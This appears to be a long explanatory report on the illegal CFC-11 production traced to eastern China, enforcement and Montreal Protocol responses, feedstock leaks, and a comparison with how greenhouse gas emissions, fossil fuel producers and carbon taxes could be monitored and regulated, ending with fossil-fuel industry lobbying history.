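Suppose there are only two regions, A and B. On Monday, every 1,000 tonnes a year emitted in A would add 2 ppt at the station and every 1,000 tonnes in B would add 1 ppt. On Thursday the wind has changed, and the figures are 1 ppt for A and 3 ppt for B. The station records 25 ppt above the background on both days. With emissions in thousands of tonnes a year:

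- Monday: 2A + B = 25
- Thursday: A + 3B = 25

Only A = 10 and B = 5 fit both days. Real studies use many regions and thousands of measurements, so no solution fits perfectly, and researchers compare the results of several models.

Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues reported in 2019 that CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was about 60 percent of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points. The increase in eastern China came mainly from Shandong, Hebei and nearby provinces, according to the scientists' account on Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

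Some speculated that the remaining 40 percent came from a second source. The global increase was 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes, and the Chinese increase was 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes. If the errors are independent, the difference is 6,000 tonnes with an uncertainty of about 8,000. The unexplained part may therefore be zero, or it may come from regions out of range of any monitoring station, including other parts of China.

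### How large the breach was

Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that unreported production added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to CFC-11 emissions from 2012 to 2019. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly emissions from old foam and equipment were falling. The lower figure assumes that they kept declining at the 2002–2012 rate, and the higher one uses TEAP's inventory of old products, which implies a much faster decline.

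The extra CFC-11 had a warming effect equivalent to between 0.77 and 2.82 billion tonnes of CO2, based on a recent estimate that each tonne of CFC-11 is equivalent to about 6,400 tonnes of CO2. The older factor of 4,700 would give 0.56 to 2.07 billion tonnes.

Emissions are lower than production because only 25 to 45 percent of the CFC-11 escapes while companies are making it and blowing the foam. The rest stays in the foam. Montzka and colleagues calculated in 2021 that unreported production probably averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. China's legal output of all CFCs had peaked at 55,000 tonnes a year. They estimated that the illegal production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank of CFC-11, the gas still held in foam and other products.

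The damage to the ozone layer should be small because the breach was short. Chipperfield and colleagues expect the breach to delay recovery of global ozone by 0.4 to 1.3 years and recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by 0.5 to 3.1 years. If total CFC-11 emissions had stayed at their 2002–2016 level, the chlorine over Antarctica would have returned to its 1980 level about 20 years late.

### China's enforcement campaign

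China had found illegal producers before the scientists published. China Daily reports that the authorities uncovered 24 cases of illegal manufacture of ozone-depleting substances, 44 of illegal use and five of illegal sale between 2010 and mid-2018. Fourteen of the cases involved CFC-11, and officials destroyed 84 tonnes of it, about 0.2 percent of TEAP's lower estimate of one year's illegal production.

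In the second half of 2018, the environment ministry checked 1,172 companies. Inspectors raided two production sites, in Liaoning and Henan, and seized 29.9 tonnes of CFC-11 and 177.6 tonnes of raw materials, according to the trade news site Cooling Post. Dialogue Earth, citing a Chinese embassy spokesperson, reports that they also investigated 19 polyurethane manufacturers and a business cluster and found one firm using CFC-11. Six cases were still open at the time. The Environmental Investigation Agency had easily found 18 users, but the inspectors arrived after the press reports, when foam makers had good reason to hide their stocks.

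The ministry disputed the 2019 study that traced the gas to eastern China but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that the ministry announced a "zero tolerance" policy and that China later brought its first prosecution over the gases. Clare Perry, who led the agency's climate campaign, welcomed these efforts but told Cooling Post that China had found only three illegal CFC-11 plants, all too small to account for the production that TEAP estimated.

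Global CFC-11 emissions nevertheless fell by 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019. By early 2020 the atmospheric concentration was falling faster than at any time since regular measurements began in the 1970s. A companion study found that eastern China's emissions in 2019 were 10,000 tonnes a year below their 2014–2017 average, a drop that accounted for about 60 percent of the global decline. Emissions fell before the pandemic, so the pandemic was not the cause.

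It is harder to say how much of this the campaign achieved. Factories that make CFC-11 also leak carbon tetrachloride, its raw material, and often make some CFC-12. Eastern China's emissions of carbon tetrachloride rose from about 6,000 tonnes a year in 2011–2012 to about 11,000 in 2014–2017, then fell back to their earlier level. The region's CFC-12 emissions fell to almost nothing after 2016. Both declines began one to two years before the drop in CFC-11. Some producers may therefore have stopped before the first paper appeared in May 2018, while foam makers used up the CFC-11 they had already bought. The inspections and publicity probably helped end the trade and discourage its return, but they may not have started the decline.

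Controlling carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, could work better than searching for the hidden plants. TEAP's estimate of illegal production implies that they needed 45,000 to 120,000 tonnes of it a year, which is hard to move unnoticed. Large chemical factories produce it as a by-product of making other solvents, and inspectors can compare how much each factory produces with how much it sells or destroys.

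### What the treaty bodies did

The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors of its own and relies on governments to enforce its limits. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosts the treaty's secretariat, called for "decisive action" in June 2018 and said it was working closely with China. That November, the parties asked the treaty's scientific and technical panels to report on the emissions and their likely sources. According to UNEP, the parties also asked for ways to close the gaps in atmospheric monitoring.

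The parties did not use the treaty's non-compliance procedure against China. That procedure mainly identifies countries whose self-reported figures exceed their limits, and China's did not. China treated the producers as criminals under its own law, so the government could present itself as an enforcer rather than a violator. This approach kept China cooperative, but it meant that no treaty body formally established who had made the gas or how much they had made.

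CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado that works with NOAA, called the episode the protocol's "first known substantive violation". Stephen Montzka said it was a major test that the protocol "appears to have passed". Emissions returned to their earlier level within about a year of becoming public knowledge. But the discovery took about five years and depended on scientists whose stations were not part of the treaty's enforcement system.

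The stations could easily have missed the source. A station can locate emissions only within about 1,000 kilometres, so the network does not cover South America, most of Africa or large parts of Asia. China's station at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, has no usable CFC-11 data after mid-2011 because local sources contaminated its measurements. Without Gosan and Hateruma, scientists would have known that emissions had risen but would have had little more than the Hawaiian samples to work out where. China Daily reported that China might start building its own background monitoring stations in 2021.

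### CFCs from legal chemical plants

Some CFC emissions come from factories operating legally. The treaty leaves feedstocks out of its limits and does not ban CFCs that form as by-products of making other chemicals, as the ETH Board's *Emissions of banned ozone-destroying chemicals increasing* explains.

The manufacture of HFC-134a is one example. One route starts with CFC-113a and turns it into CFC-114a, which then reacts with hydrogen:

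- CF₃CCl₃ + HF → CF₃CCl₂F + HCl
- CF₃CCl₂F + 2H₂ → CF₃CH₂F + 2HCl

In theory the process consumes all of both CFCs, but some gas escapes from valves, vents and storage tanks, and the treaty does not limit those losses. CFC-115 forms as a by-product of making HFC-125, another refrigerant.

Emissions of five minor CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020. Scimex's *Some ozone-threatening chloroflurocarbons are still on the rise in our atmosphere*, which summarises research led by Luke Western of the University of Bristol, links CFC-113a, CFC-114a and CFC-115 to the production of other chemicals. The researchers could not explain the increase in the other two. In 2020, emissions of the five were as damaging to ozone as 4,200 tonnes of CFC-11, about a third of the increase in annual CFC-11 emissions during the illegal production. They had the same warming effect as 47 million tonnes of CO2.

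Legal leaks of feedstock chemicals, mainly carbon tetrachloride, may do more lasting harm than the illegal CFC-11, the best-known breach of the treaty. According to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), eliminating all feedstock emissions of ozone-depleting substances could return chlorine over the middle latitudes to its 1980 level almost four years sooner. The illegal CFC-11 is expected to delay global ozone recovery by about a year, although this is a slightly different measure.

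How much carbon tetrachloride a feedstock plant loses is disputed. Companies made about 203,000 tonnes of it for feedstock and similar uses in 2014. TEAP estimated that CFC-11 factories lose between 0.3 and 5 percent of the carbon tetrachloride they handle. At those rates, losses would be between 600 and 10,000 tonnes a year, but the amount in the air implies emissions of about 39,000 tonnes. Other sources must account for the rest, such as the plants that make the chemical, old waste sites and unreported uses.

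The same discrepancy exists in the United States. NOAA's Lei Hu and colleagues estimated in 2016, from air samples, that the country emitted about 4,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year between 2008 and 2012. Companies had reported about 60 tonnes a year to the EPA's register of toxic releases. Landfills and contaminated ground, which company reports don't fully cover, could explain part of the difference. But emissions were highest around industrial areas, especially in Texas and Louisiana, a pattern that fits chemical plants better than landfills.

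Measurements at a plant's boundary, known as fenceline monitoring, could help settle such disputes. In 2023 the American branch of the Environmental Investigation Agency used a portable infrared analyser at the edge of two fluorochemical plants, Chemours's in Texas and Honeywell's in Louisiana, and reported a range of fluorinated gases in the air outside. The measurements showed that gas was leaving the sites, but not how much escaped in a year.

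To estimate how much CFC a plant is leaking, an inspector needs the size of the plume and the wind speed. If a plume is 200 metres wide and 50 metres high, and the wind blows at 3 metres a second, 30,000 cubic metres of polluted air cross the fence every second. With 0.1 milligrams of CFC in each cubic metre, the plant is losing 3 grams a second, or about 95 tonnes a year. If the plume is 100 metres high, the figure doubles. Leaks also come in bursts, so one afternoon's measurement can be far from the yearly average. Permanent instruments on several sides of each plant would give much better figures, and the total cost of installing them would be low because there are few such plants.

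By 2025 and 2026 the main argument was over the feedstock exemption. Campaigners wanted governments to restrict it to uses with no alternative and to require plants to measure their leaks. Producers replied that feedstocks become useful products, including refrigerants that warm the climate less than HFCs, and that well-run plants lose very little. Leak rates matter to both arguments because a plant that loses 0.3 percent of its feedstock poses a much smaller problem than one that loses 5 percent. The question of how much plants emit also applies, on a larger scale, to HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22.

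The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Chemical Nightmare* lists CFC-11, carbon tetrachloride and HCFC-141b as unresolved cases of possible hidden production. The gap between modelled and observed HCFC-141b emissions since 2017 is still unexplained.

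## Greenhouse gas emissions by source, sector and producer

Comparing two dozen CFC producers with billions of greenhouse gas emitters mixes different stages of the chain, because it counts CFCs where they were made and carbon dioxide where it is emitted. CFCs also had a vast number of final users, and the companies that mine coal and pump oil and gas are the equivalent producers for carbon dioxide.

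### Sectors and final users

Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026) reports greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 of 54.1 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, or 55 billion with land use, based on EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database. UNEP's estimate, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), is 58.4 billion. Climate TRACE, a coalition of research groups that relies heavily on satellite data, estimates 60.6 billion, according to Down To Earth's *GHG emissions reached all-time high in 2025*.

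Estimates of fossil CO2 differ by about 4 percent, while estimates of total greenhouse gas emissions differ by 12 percent. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts energy-related CO2 in 2025 at nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4 percent to 38.2 billion in 2026, which also implies about 38.4 billion in 2025. EDGAR's figure for CO2 is about 39.9 billion. Researchers can estimate fossil CO2 from fuel sales records, but they have to infer how much methane cattle breathe out or how much carbon a cleared forest held.

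UNEP's breakdown for 2023 covers all the gases and includes land use. The counts of sources are rough.

| Sector | Share of emissions | Final sources |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat | 26% | Several thousand large fossil-fuel power stations, about 2,400 of them coal-fired |
| Industry | 20% | A few thousand cement, steel and chemical works, and many smaller factories |
| Transport | 15% | About 1.5 billion cars, lorries and buses, plus ships and aircraft |
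| Farming | 11% | About 600 million farms |
| Producing coal, oil and gas | 10% | Several thousand mines and more than a million wells |
| Land-use change, mainly deforestation | 7% | Millions of farmers, ranchers and loggers |
| Buildings (fuel burned on site) | 6% | Over 2 billion households, plus shops and offices |
| Waste and other | 4% | Landfills, sewage works and open dumps |

Newer figures put electricity's share of emissions at 26 percent in Climate TRACE's data and nearly 30 percent in EDGAR's, but the two sources probably have similar figures for power station emissions and differ mainly in their totals. Climate TRACE reports that the sector's emissions fell by 20.3 million tonnes in 2025, or 0.13 percent, so they must have been about 15.6 billion tonnes. That is 26 percent of Climate TRACE's total of 60.6 billion tonnes and 29 percent of EDGAR's 54.1 billion.

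Greenhouse gas emissions are more concentrated than a count of billions of sources suggests, even at the point of release. Coal-fired power stations emit about 10 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, nearly a fifth of all greenhouse gas emissions, from about 2,400 sites. The average site emits about 4 million tonnes a year, as much as a million road vehicles. Households directly burn fuel only in their homes and cars. They also use a large part of the electricity, but power companies burn the fuel to generate it.

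Farms are the most numerous major source of greenhouse gases after homes and vehicles. About 70 percent of the world's farms are smaller than a hectare, while the largest 1 percent cover more than 70 percent of farmland. A rule for big farms would therefore apply to much of the land, but it would still require a few million inspections a year, far more than any environmental agency carries out.

### Power stations and factories that already report

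Governments already count emissions at large plants. Under the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, each plant must measure its emissions and hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. Plants can trade allowances, and the EU lowers the total number each year. China started a national trading system in 2021 with about 2,200 power companies and added about 1,500 steel, cement and aluminium companies in 2025. The United States has no national trading system for carbon, but since 2010 the EPA has required large emitters to report their emissions.

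| Programme | Who reports | Emissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| EU emissions trading | About 9,000 plants, plus airlines and shipping companies | About 40% of EU greenhouse gases |
| China's national trading system | About 3,700 companies | Over 60% of China's CO2 |
| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program | About 8,200 facilities and suppliers | 85–90% of US greenhouse gases, including those from fuel that suppliers sell to others |

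Excluding suppliers, the American facilities emit somewhat less than half of the national total. Together the three programmes cover about 21,000 plants and companies, which release roughly 12 billion tonnes a year at their own sites, a little over a fifth of world emissions.

The EU could have collected the same information from fewer companies by regulating fuel suppliers. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) suggests that it regulated plants instead because it wanted to leave out transport, whose fuel its members already taxed heavily. A rule on refineries would have covered petrol automatically. The EU has since adopted a second trading system for road fuel and heating, due to start in 2028, which covers fuel suppliers rather than individual drivers and households.

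The American reporting programme may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 categories of source. In the oil and gas industry, local gas distributors would stop reporting permanently and the other nine parts would not report again until 2034 (EPA, 2025). EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October 2026 but changed nothing else. *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the agency expected to settle the repeal by then, but the EPA had announced no final repeal by early December.

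Many companies that report their emissions want the federal reporting programme to survive in some form. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, notes that many industry commenters asked the EPA to keep at least part of it, and that companies may now face separate state rules. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, found that oil and gas companies wanted weaker methane rules but relied on the federal system.

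National totals have also become harder to get. The EPA failed to publish its annual greenhouse gas inventory two years in a row, and the University of Maryland compiled one instead (Lyon, *The University of Maryland steps up to develop a U.S. Greenhouse Gas Inventory*, 2026). Volunteers have copied the facility data in case the agency takes it down (SEJ, *EDGI Spares Soon-Hidden Climate Data*, 2026). The number of sources did not cause these problems, since about 8,000 sites reported for more than a decade before the government decided it no longer wanted their reports.

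### The companies that extract the fuel

The best-known count at the upstream stage is the Carbon Majors database. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute, an American research group, first published it in 2013, and the British think tank InfluenceMap now runs it. Its compilers take each company's output of coal, oil and gas, mostly from the company's own reports, and multiply it by the carbon dioxide (CO2) each fuel emits per unit burned. A company that sells 100 million tonnes of coal, which emits roughly 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, therefore accounts for about 200 million tonnes of CO2, whoever burns the coal. The compilers then add emissions from the company's own flaring, venting, fuel use and methane leaks. For cement, they count only the CO2 that limestone gives off in the kiln, because they already count the kiln fuel's emissions under the fuel's producer.

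By this method, 166 producers accounted for 80 percent of the world's CO2 from fossil fuels and cement in 2024, and 32 companies accounted for more than half. The top ten companies accounted for 27.6 percent, and InfluenceMap classes all ten as fully or majority state-owned.

| Company | Country | Main product | Share of world fossil and cement CO2, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Oil | 4.28% |
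| Coal India | India | Coal | 3.92% |
| CHN Energy | China | Coal | 3.91% |
| National Iranian Oil Company | Iran | Oil and gas | 3.13% |
| Gazprom | Russia | Gas | 2.76% |
| Jinneng Group | China | Coal | 2.63% |
| Rosneft | Russia | Oil | 1.79% |
| Shandong Energy | China | Coal | 1.74% |
| CNPC | China | Oil and gas | 1.70% |
| China National Coal Group | China | Coal | 1.70% |

The five largest investor-owned companies, the Western oil companies ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, ConocoPhillips and BP, together accounted for only 5.5 percent of emissions.

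"Half" also refers only to CO2 from fossil fuels and cement. Those emissions were about 38.6 billion tonnes in 2024, so half is about 19.3 billion tonnes, roughly a third of all greenhouse gas emissions.

The count of 32 depends on what is treated as one producer. The database lists China's whole cement industry, which consists of hundreds of firms, as a single entry with 2.46 percent of the world total. By InfluenceMap's published percentages, reaching half takes the 30 largest entries if that one is included and the 33 largest companies if it is left out, so the data support only a figure of "about 30." Grouping made a much larger difference in InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024), an earlier edition, which traced 80 percent of CO2 from 2016 to 2022 to 57 producers. Nation-states made up 38 percent of the emissions in that edition, largely because it entered Chinese coal as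 one producer. The later edition divides Chinese coal among companies, and reaching 80 percent takes 166 producers.

Half of fossil fuel carbon emissions came from 38 companies in 2019, 36 in 2023 and 32 in 2024, according to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*. The number fell partly because the largest companies grew; about two-thirds of them increased their emissions in 2024. Mergers also lowered the count. In 2020, for example, the Chinese province of Shanxi merged several of its coal groups into Jinneng, which reduced the number of producers without closing a mine.

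The usual objection to attributing emissions to producers is that it blames them for their customers' choices, such as driving or generating power from coal instead of wind. This matters a great deal for assigning moral or legal responsibility, and there is no agreed way to divide the blame between seller and buyer. It matters less for choosing where to regulate. Governments limited DuPont's output of CFCs even though the company did not release most of the CFCs it made. A separate problem is that adding the producer figures to the emissions that power stations report would count the same CO2 twice.

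A more practical objection is that a company's share of emissions doesn't show how much they would fall if the company closed. If one producer withdraws, the price rises, some buyers use less, and rival producers sell more. Let *d* be the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and *s* the percentage by which rivals raise their output. The part of the withdrawn fuel that stays unburned is then

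*d* / (*d* + *s*)

When a fossil fuel company closes, other producers replace part of its output. If the price elasticity of demand (*d*) is 0.3 and the elasticity of the other producers' supply (*s*) is 0.6, only a third of the company's output goes unreplaced. Closing a company that accounts for 1.5 billion tonnes of CO2 would cut emissions by about 500 million tonnes. If a treaty bound all the producers, *s* would be zero and emissions would fall by the full 1.5 billion tonnes. CFC negotiators faced the same problem with countries outside the Montreal Protocol, which is one reason they banned CFC trade with those countries.

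### How many companies a carbon tax would need to reach

A government can only regulate companies in its own territory, so a national count is more useful to it than a global one. Metcalf and Weisbach looked for the points in the American economy where the fewest taxpayers handle the most carbon. They reasoned that a tonne of a given fuel emits the same amount of CO2 whenever and wherever it is burned, so taxing the fuel works as well as taxing the emissions. They also reasoned that the cost falls on the same people whoever pays the tax, because refiners pass it on to drivers. The government can therefore tax whichever stage is cheapest to administer.

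| Source | Where to collect the tax | Number in the US, 2005–08 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Refineries | 146 |
| Coal | Mines | 1,438 |
| Natural gas | The largest operators, with over 93% of output | 500 |
| Imported gas | Pipeline crossings and liquefied gas terminals | 55 |
| Cement (CO2 from limestone) | Plants, which belonged to 39 companies | 116 |
| Steel and iron | Mills | 23 |
| Landfill methane | Landfill sites | 1,800 |

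The four fuel rows add up to about 2,100 points. Spending five days a month at each, as in the example of the refrigerant factories, would take about 640 inspectors. The country had 247 million registered vehicles at the time, and testing each once a year, at five a day per inspector, would take about 247,000 inspectors.

Taxing fuels further up the supply chain reduces the number of taxpayers more for some fuels than for others. Nearly 93 percent of American coal went to power stations, which had 1,470 coal-fired units, about as many as there were mines. Metcalf and Weisbach preferred to tax the mines because mines also release methane, which the same taxpayers could report.

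The working paper *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (2009) concluded that a tax could reach about 80 percent of US emissions through fewer than 3,000 taxpayers, and almost 90 percent at a modest extra cost. A 2014 Brookings paper also gives fewer than 3,000 for 80 percent. *Pro Growth Carbon Tax* (2019), from the Alliance for Market Solutions, which campaigns for the tax, gives about 2,300 for the same share and about 6,000 for close to 90 percent. The three papers may rely on the same underlying counts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent studies would be. Better evidence is that the United States already collects taxes this way. Coal producers have paid a federal tax on each ton since 1978 to fund benefits for miners with black lung disease, and the federal petrol tax is collected on fuel leaving about 1,300 storage terminals.

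The count has fallen since 2009. The country now has about 130 refineries and fewer than 600 coal mines.

Countries already check their CO2 figures by adding up the fuel they extract and import and subtracting what they export, which is close to the Montreal Protocol's definition of consumption. A country that mines 50 million tonnes of coal, imports 30 million and exports 10 million burns about 70 million if its stocks don't change.

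International transport is harder to tax. The Chicago Convention of 1944 restricts taxes on fuel in aircraft flying between countries, and ships can refuel wherever fuel is untaxed. Governments would need to refund the tax on carbon that never reaches the air because it stays in tar or underground storage.

A carbon tax collected from 2,100 companies would also raise prices for consumers. Metcalf and Weisbach estimate that a tax of $25 a tonne would add about 22 cents to a gallon of petrol and about 2.5 cents to a kilowatt-hour of coal-fired electricity. They cite a study of a $15 tax in which the poorest tenth of households pay 3.7 percent of their income and the richest tenth 0.8 percent. Metcalf and Weisbach would compensate people by cutting other taxes. Even so, voters see the price of petrol every week, whereas refrigerator owners could not notice the price of CFCs.

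### Emissions with no control point

Fossil fuels produce about 80 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in the United States and similar countries, and a smaller share in many poorer ones. Farming and deforestation produce about 18 percent of the world total, which is most of what upstream rules on fuel would miss.

Cattle and other ruminants emit methane as they digest. Metering each animal is impractical, so American officials multiply the number of cattle of each type in each region by average emissions per animal, which depend on diet. Metcalf and Weisbach suggest a tax per head on the same basis, with a lower rate for farmers who can prove they use feed that reduces methane. Denmark plans to tax livestock emissions from 2030 and would be the first country to do so. Governments would still have to collect such a tax from every cattle farm, or from the slaughterhouses and dairies that buy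 from them.

Nitrous oxide from soils is harder still. Three-quarters of American emissions of the gas come from farming, almost 4 percent of the country's greenhouse gases. Fertiliser comes from a small number of factories, which looks like a control point, but the amount of fertiliser is a poor guide to the emissions. International guidelines assume that about 1 percent of the nitrogen in fertiliser escapes as nitrous oxide, with a range of 0.2 to 1.8 percent. A tonne of nitrogen then causes

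1 × 0.01 × 44/28 × 273 ≈ 4.3 tonnes of CO2-equivalent

where 44/28 converts nitrogen to nitrous oxide and 273 is the warming effect of the gas relative to CO2. At either end of the range the answer is 0.9 or 7.7 tonnes, depending on soil, weather and timing. A tonne of CFC-12, by contrast, does the same damage wherever it escapes. Only about a fifth of American nitrous oxide came from artificial fertiliser, and Metcalf and Weisbach warn that taxing it could lead farmers to spread more manure, which also releases the gas.

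Many producers clear forest, but they sometimes sell to only a few buyers. In 2006 the main soya traders in Brazil agreed not to buy beans grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon, so a handful of companies could influence thousands of farms. The agreement did little about cattle ranchers, who clear far more forest and sell through many more intermediaries.

Some sources that seem scattered are easier to count than they look. Nearly two-thirds of American coal-mine methane came from underground mines, whose ventilation shafts collect it for safety reasons. EPA estimates suggested that a price of $15 a tonne would eliminate almost 86 percent of all coal-mine methane. A price of $45 a tonne could eliminate more than 80 percent of landfill methane.

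### What satellites can attribute to a single source

Satellites can now find large methane leaks and often the individual site responsible. The European instrument TROPOMI scans the whole planet daily, but its pixels are several kilometres across and it detects only the largest leaks, roughly ten tonnes an hour or more. Satellites from the Canadian company GHGSat and the American non-profit Carbon Mapper take much sharper pictures of small areas and can detect leaks of around 100 kilograms an hour in good conditions. Operators use wide-area scans like TROPOMI's to decide where to point these sharper satellites.

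Carbon dioxide is much harder to attribute because the air already contains so much of it. Every square metre of ground has about 6.7 kilograms of CO2 above it and only about 11 grams of methane. Suppose the wind blows at 5 metres a second across a plume 2 kilometres wide:

| Source | Emission rate | Added to the air above each square metre | Increase over background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coal power station (CO2) | 480 tonnes an hour | 13 grams | 0.2% |
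| Leaking gas well (methane) | 1 tonne an hour | 0.03 grams | 0.25% |

The power station releases 480 times as much gas by weight but is slightly harder to detect from space. NASA's OCO-2 satellite has measured the plumes of individual large coal plants on days when its narrow track passed just downwind. Europe is preparing the CO2M satellites, which will cover a much wider strip and should regularly detect emissions from large power stations and cities.

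For most sites, published estimates are based on activity rather than measurements of the gas itself. Climate TRACE uses signs such as steam from cooling towers to work out how often a plant is running, then combines this with the plant's capacity and fuel type to estimate its emissions. It can therefore publish figures within months. For example, Climate TRACE (2026) reports changes by country and sector for June 2026. But a plant that captures its CO2, or burns dirtier coal than the records show, could look the same from above as one that does neither.

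Satellites cannot measure the nitrous oxide from a field, the exhaust of a car or the methane from a small herd. Clouds, snow and open water interfere with the instruments, and in a crowded gas field a plume may come from any of several companies' pipes. Satellites record forest clearing well, even on plots of less than a hectare, but they cannot identify who ordered it or measure the carbon lost.

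UNEP runs a service that alerts governments and companies to large methane plumes, but by late 2025 they had responded to only about one alert in eight. China, by contrast, had a treaty limit to enforce once its CFC-11 emissions became public.

### CFCs and carbon dioxide, stage by stage

| Stage | CFCs | CO2 from fossil fuels and cement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest producer | DuPont, about a quarter of the world market | Saudi Aramco, 4.3% |
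| Producers needed for half of the world total | At least 3 | About 30 |
| Producers needed for about four-fifths | 18 (84% in 1981) | 166 (80% in 2024) |
| Points of control in the United States | 11 companies with rights to supply the market | About 2,100 mines, refineries, gas operators and import points |
| Midstream users | Aerosol fillers, refrigerator makers and foam makers, over 1,000 of the last in China alone | About 21,000 plants and companies reporting in the EU, China and the United States, including some fuel suppliers |
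| Final users | Hundreds of millions of households, and tens of millions of American cars | Over 2 billion households and about 1.5 billion vehicles |
| Share released by the producers themselves | Under 2% | A little over 10%, including methane |

CFCs and fossil fuels are most alike at the bottom of the table, where neither could be policed, but fossil fuels have roughly ten times as many producers. Thirty companies in 17 countries will find it harder to agree than three, and no fossil fuel producer could shift the whole industry by announcing a new policy, as DuPont did in 1986 and 1988. Still, 166 producers are fewer than the governments that ratified the Montreal Protocol, and a determined agency could check them all. The larger obstacle is that the biggest producers belong to the governments that would have to regulate them.

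Limits on fuel would also affect emissions sooner than limits on CFCs did. Foam can hold its gas for decades, whereas most coal, oil and gas is burned within months of extraction, so there would be little stored fuel left to burn. The equipment lasts longer. If producers stopped selling petrol, the owners of 1.5 billion vehicles would still need it, as some American motorists still needed CFC-12 after 1996.

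## Fossil fuel producers as opponents of climate policy

In June 1989, less than two years after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, 16 American companies and trade associations formed the Global Climate Coalition. The sociologist Robert Brulle writes in *Advocating inaction* (2022) that they had seen the protocol impose mandatory cuts on the chemical industry and wanted to prevent the same for carbon dioxide. When the coalition formed, DuPont and Hoechst had already announced they would stop making CFCs. Fossil fuel companies and their largest customers spent the next decade opposing any binding limit on carbon dioxide emissions.

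### The Global Climate Coalition

The coalition began as a committee of the National Association of Manufacturers and had 79 members by June 1991. On average, electric utilities made up about 22 percent of its membership, and coal, steel and railway companies together made up about the same share. Oil and gas organisations made up only 15 percent, but one of them, the American Petroleum Institute (API), represented all the major oil companies. The CFC producers' Alliance had also combined manufacturers with their customers.

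Brulle reconstructed the coalition's history from tax filings, congressional testimony, press reports, archives and interviews. He found records of only $8.3 million in spending, nearly all of it between 1994 and 2001. In 1994 each member paid between $2,500 and $10,000 in dues, a trivial sum for a power company, so free riding did little to hinder organising.

The coalition's representatives made the same three arguments for years: the science was uncertain, emissions cuts would damage the economy, and developing countries should have to cut emissions too. In July 1989 the coalition published a study predicting that a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2000 would raise power costs by 20 percent for industry and 15 percent for households. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of its studies, later said that the studies did not fully examine the cost of doing nothing.

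The coalition got most of what it wanted at first. The 1992 climate treaty contained no binding cuts, and the Clinton administration's 1993 plan relied on voluntary measures. But in 1995 governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate binding targets, and the UN's scientific panel concluded that humans were probably affecting the climate. The coalition's scientists told it in an internal memo that the sceptics' arguments were almost all false, but it joined a public attack on Ben Santer, the lead author of the panel's key chapter. Governments still endorsed the panel's report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October.

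The coalition did better with arguments about cost and fairness. It helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in July 1997. A linked group then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, exempted developing countries, and President Clinton never sent it to the Senate.

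After Kyoto, the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, but most members thought the Senate had already settled the matter. Over the next few years, most of the major oil and car companies left under pressure from shareholders and campaigners. President Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, and the coalition disbanded in January 2002.

According to notes prepared for a White House meeting with the coalition in June 2001, Bush had rejected Kyoto partly because of the group's input. But officials have reason to flatter their visitors, and Brulle points out that other industry groups, large companies and think tanks also worked against climate policy. The Senate's unanimous vote also suggests that senators had their own reasons to object, such as the cost to workers in their states. The coalition probably strengthened an opposition that would have been substantial without it.

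BP's departure had much less effect than DuPont's change of position on CFCs. DuPont led its industry, and the other producers had to follow it into substitutes or lose customers. BP was one oil company among many, and its rivals could keep selling oil whatever BP said.

### What companies spend on lobbying

Since the late 1990s, American lobbyists have had to file public reports of their spending. Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched nearly two million lobbying records for terms such as "global warming", "carbon" and "cap and trade", and found 64,162 reports that matched. He then estimated each sector's spending on climate lobbying from the share of its reports that matched. If a sector spent $100 million in a year and 12 percent of its reports mentioned climate, he counted $12 million as climate lobbying.

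By this method, organisations spent more than $2 billion on climate lobbying between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying.

| Sector | Climate lobbying, 2000–2016 ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Electric utilities | 554 |
| Fossil fuels | 370 |
| Transport | 252 |

These three sectors and the general business associations outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about 10 to 1. Total spending stayed below $50 million a year until 2006, then rose to $362 million in 2009, when the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill to cap emissions and let companies trade permits. It fell after Republicans won the House in 2010 and a climate law became less likely.

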